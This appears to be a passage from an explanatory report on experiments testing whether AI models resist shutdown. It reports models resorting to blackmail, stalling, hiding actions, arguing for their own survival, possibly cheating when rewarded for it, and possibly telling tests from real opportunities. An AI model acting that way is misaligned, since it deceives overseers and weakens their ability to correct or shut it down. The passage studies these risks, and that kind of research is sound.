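Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Later models' perfect scores are better evidence than those of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because those two are the only released models that trained on similar scenarios. The improvement may not extend to every kind of resistance. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely hid its actions or acted directly to save itself, but it often stalled. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would decide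 to do something catastrophic.

The same researchers found that reinforcement learning did not undo their improvements, and the models' behaviour continued to improve. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not show what would happen if developers rewarded a model mainly for finishing week-long projects. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

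Training can also create a tendency towards self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. For example, one answer was that shutdown would lose accumulated context and leave work unfinished. The model then argued for its own survival in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. It could have learned this as an attitude, without working out that survival would help it achieve anything else.

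### Systems with a real chance of success

The experiments weaken the claim that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone deliberately built in that drive. Both o3 and Claude Opus 4 resisted, though their developers presumably didn't want them to. But they did so to finish a task, imitate a character or avoid deletion in a scenario set at an invented company. None of the tests offered them a realistic chance of lasting power over people.

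A model that declines to blackmail a supervisor may object to blackmail or may merely expect it to fail. Only the objection would restrain a system that could easily succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether breaking a rule would work, but only for small acts such as suppressing a message.

Existing models also show no clear trend between capability and resistance. The most capable models in Palisade's study resisted the most, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, both recent and highly capable, were among the least resistant in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Developers changed their training methods as well as their models' abilities between the two sets of models, so it's hard to tell how greater capability alone would affect resistance.

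A model that never fails a test may still fail on rare occasions. If a behaviour never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1,000 successes out of 1,000 are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. This limit applies only if real requests resemble the test. Running more trials would not help much if a superintelligence could tell a test from a real opportunity.

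A more informative experiment would make success look likely to the model and test whether its behaviour changed. It would work only if the model believed the set-up, and a more capable model would probably be harder to fool.
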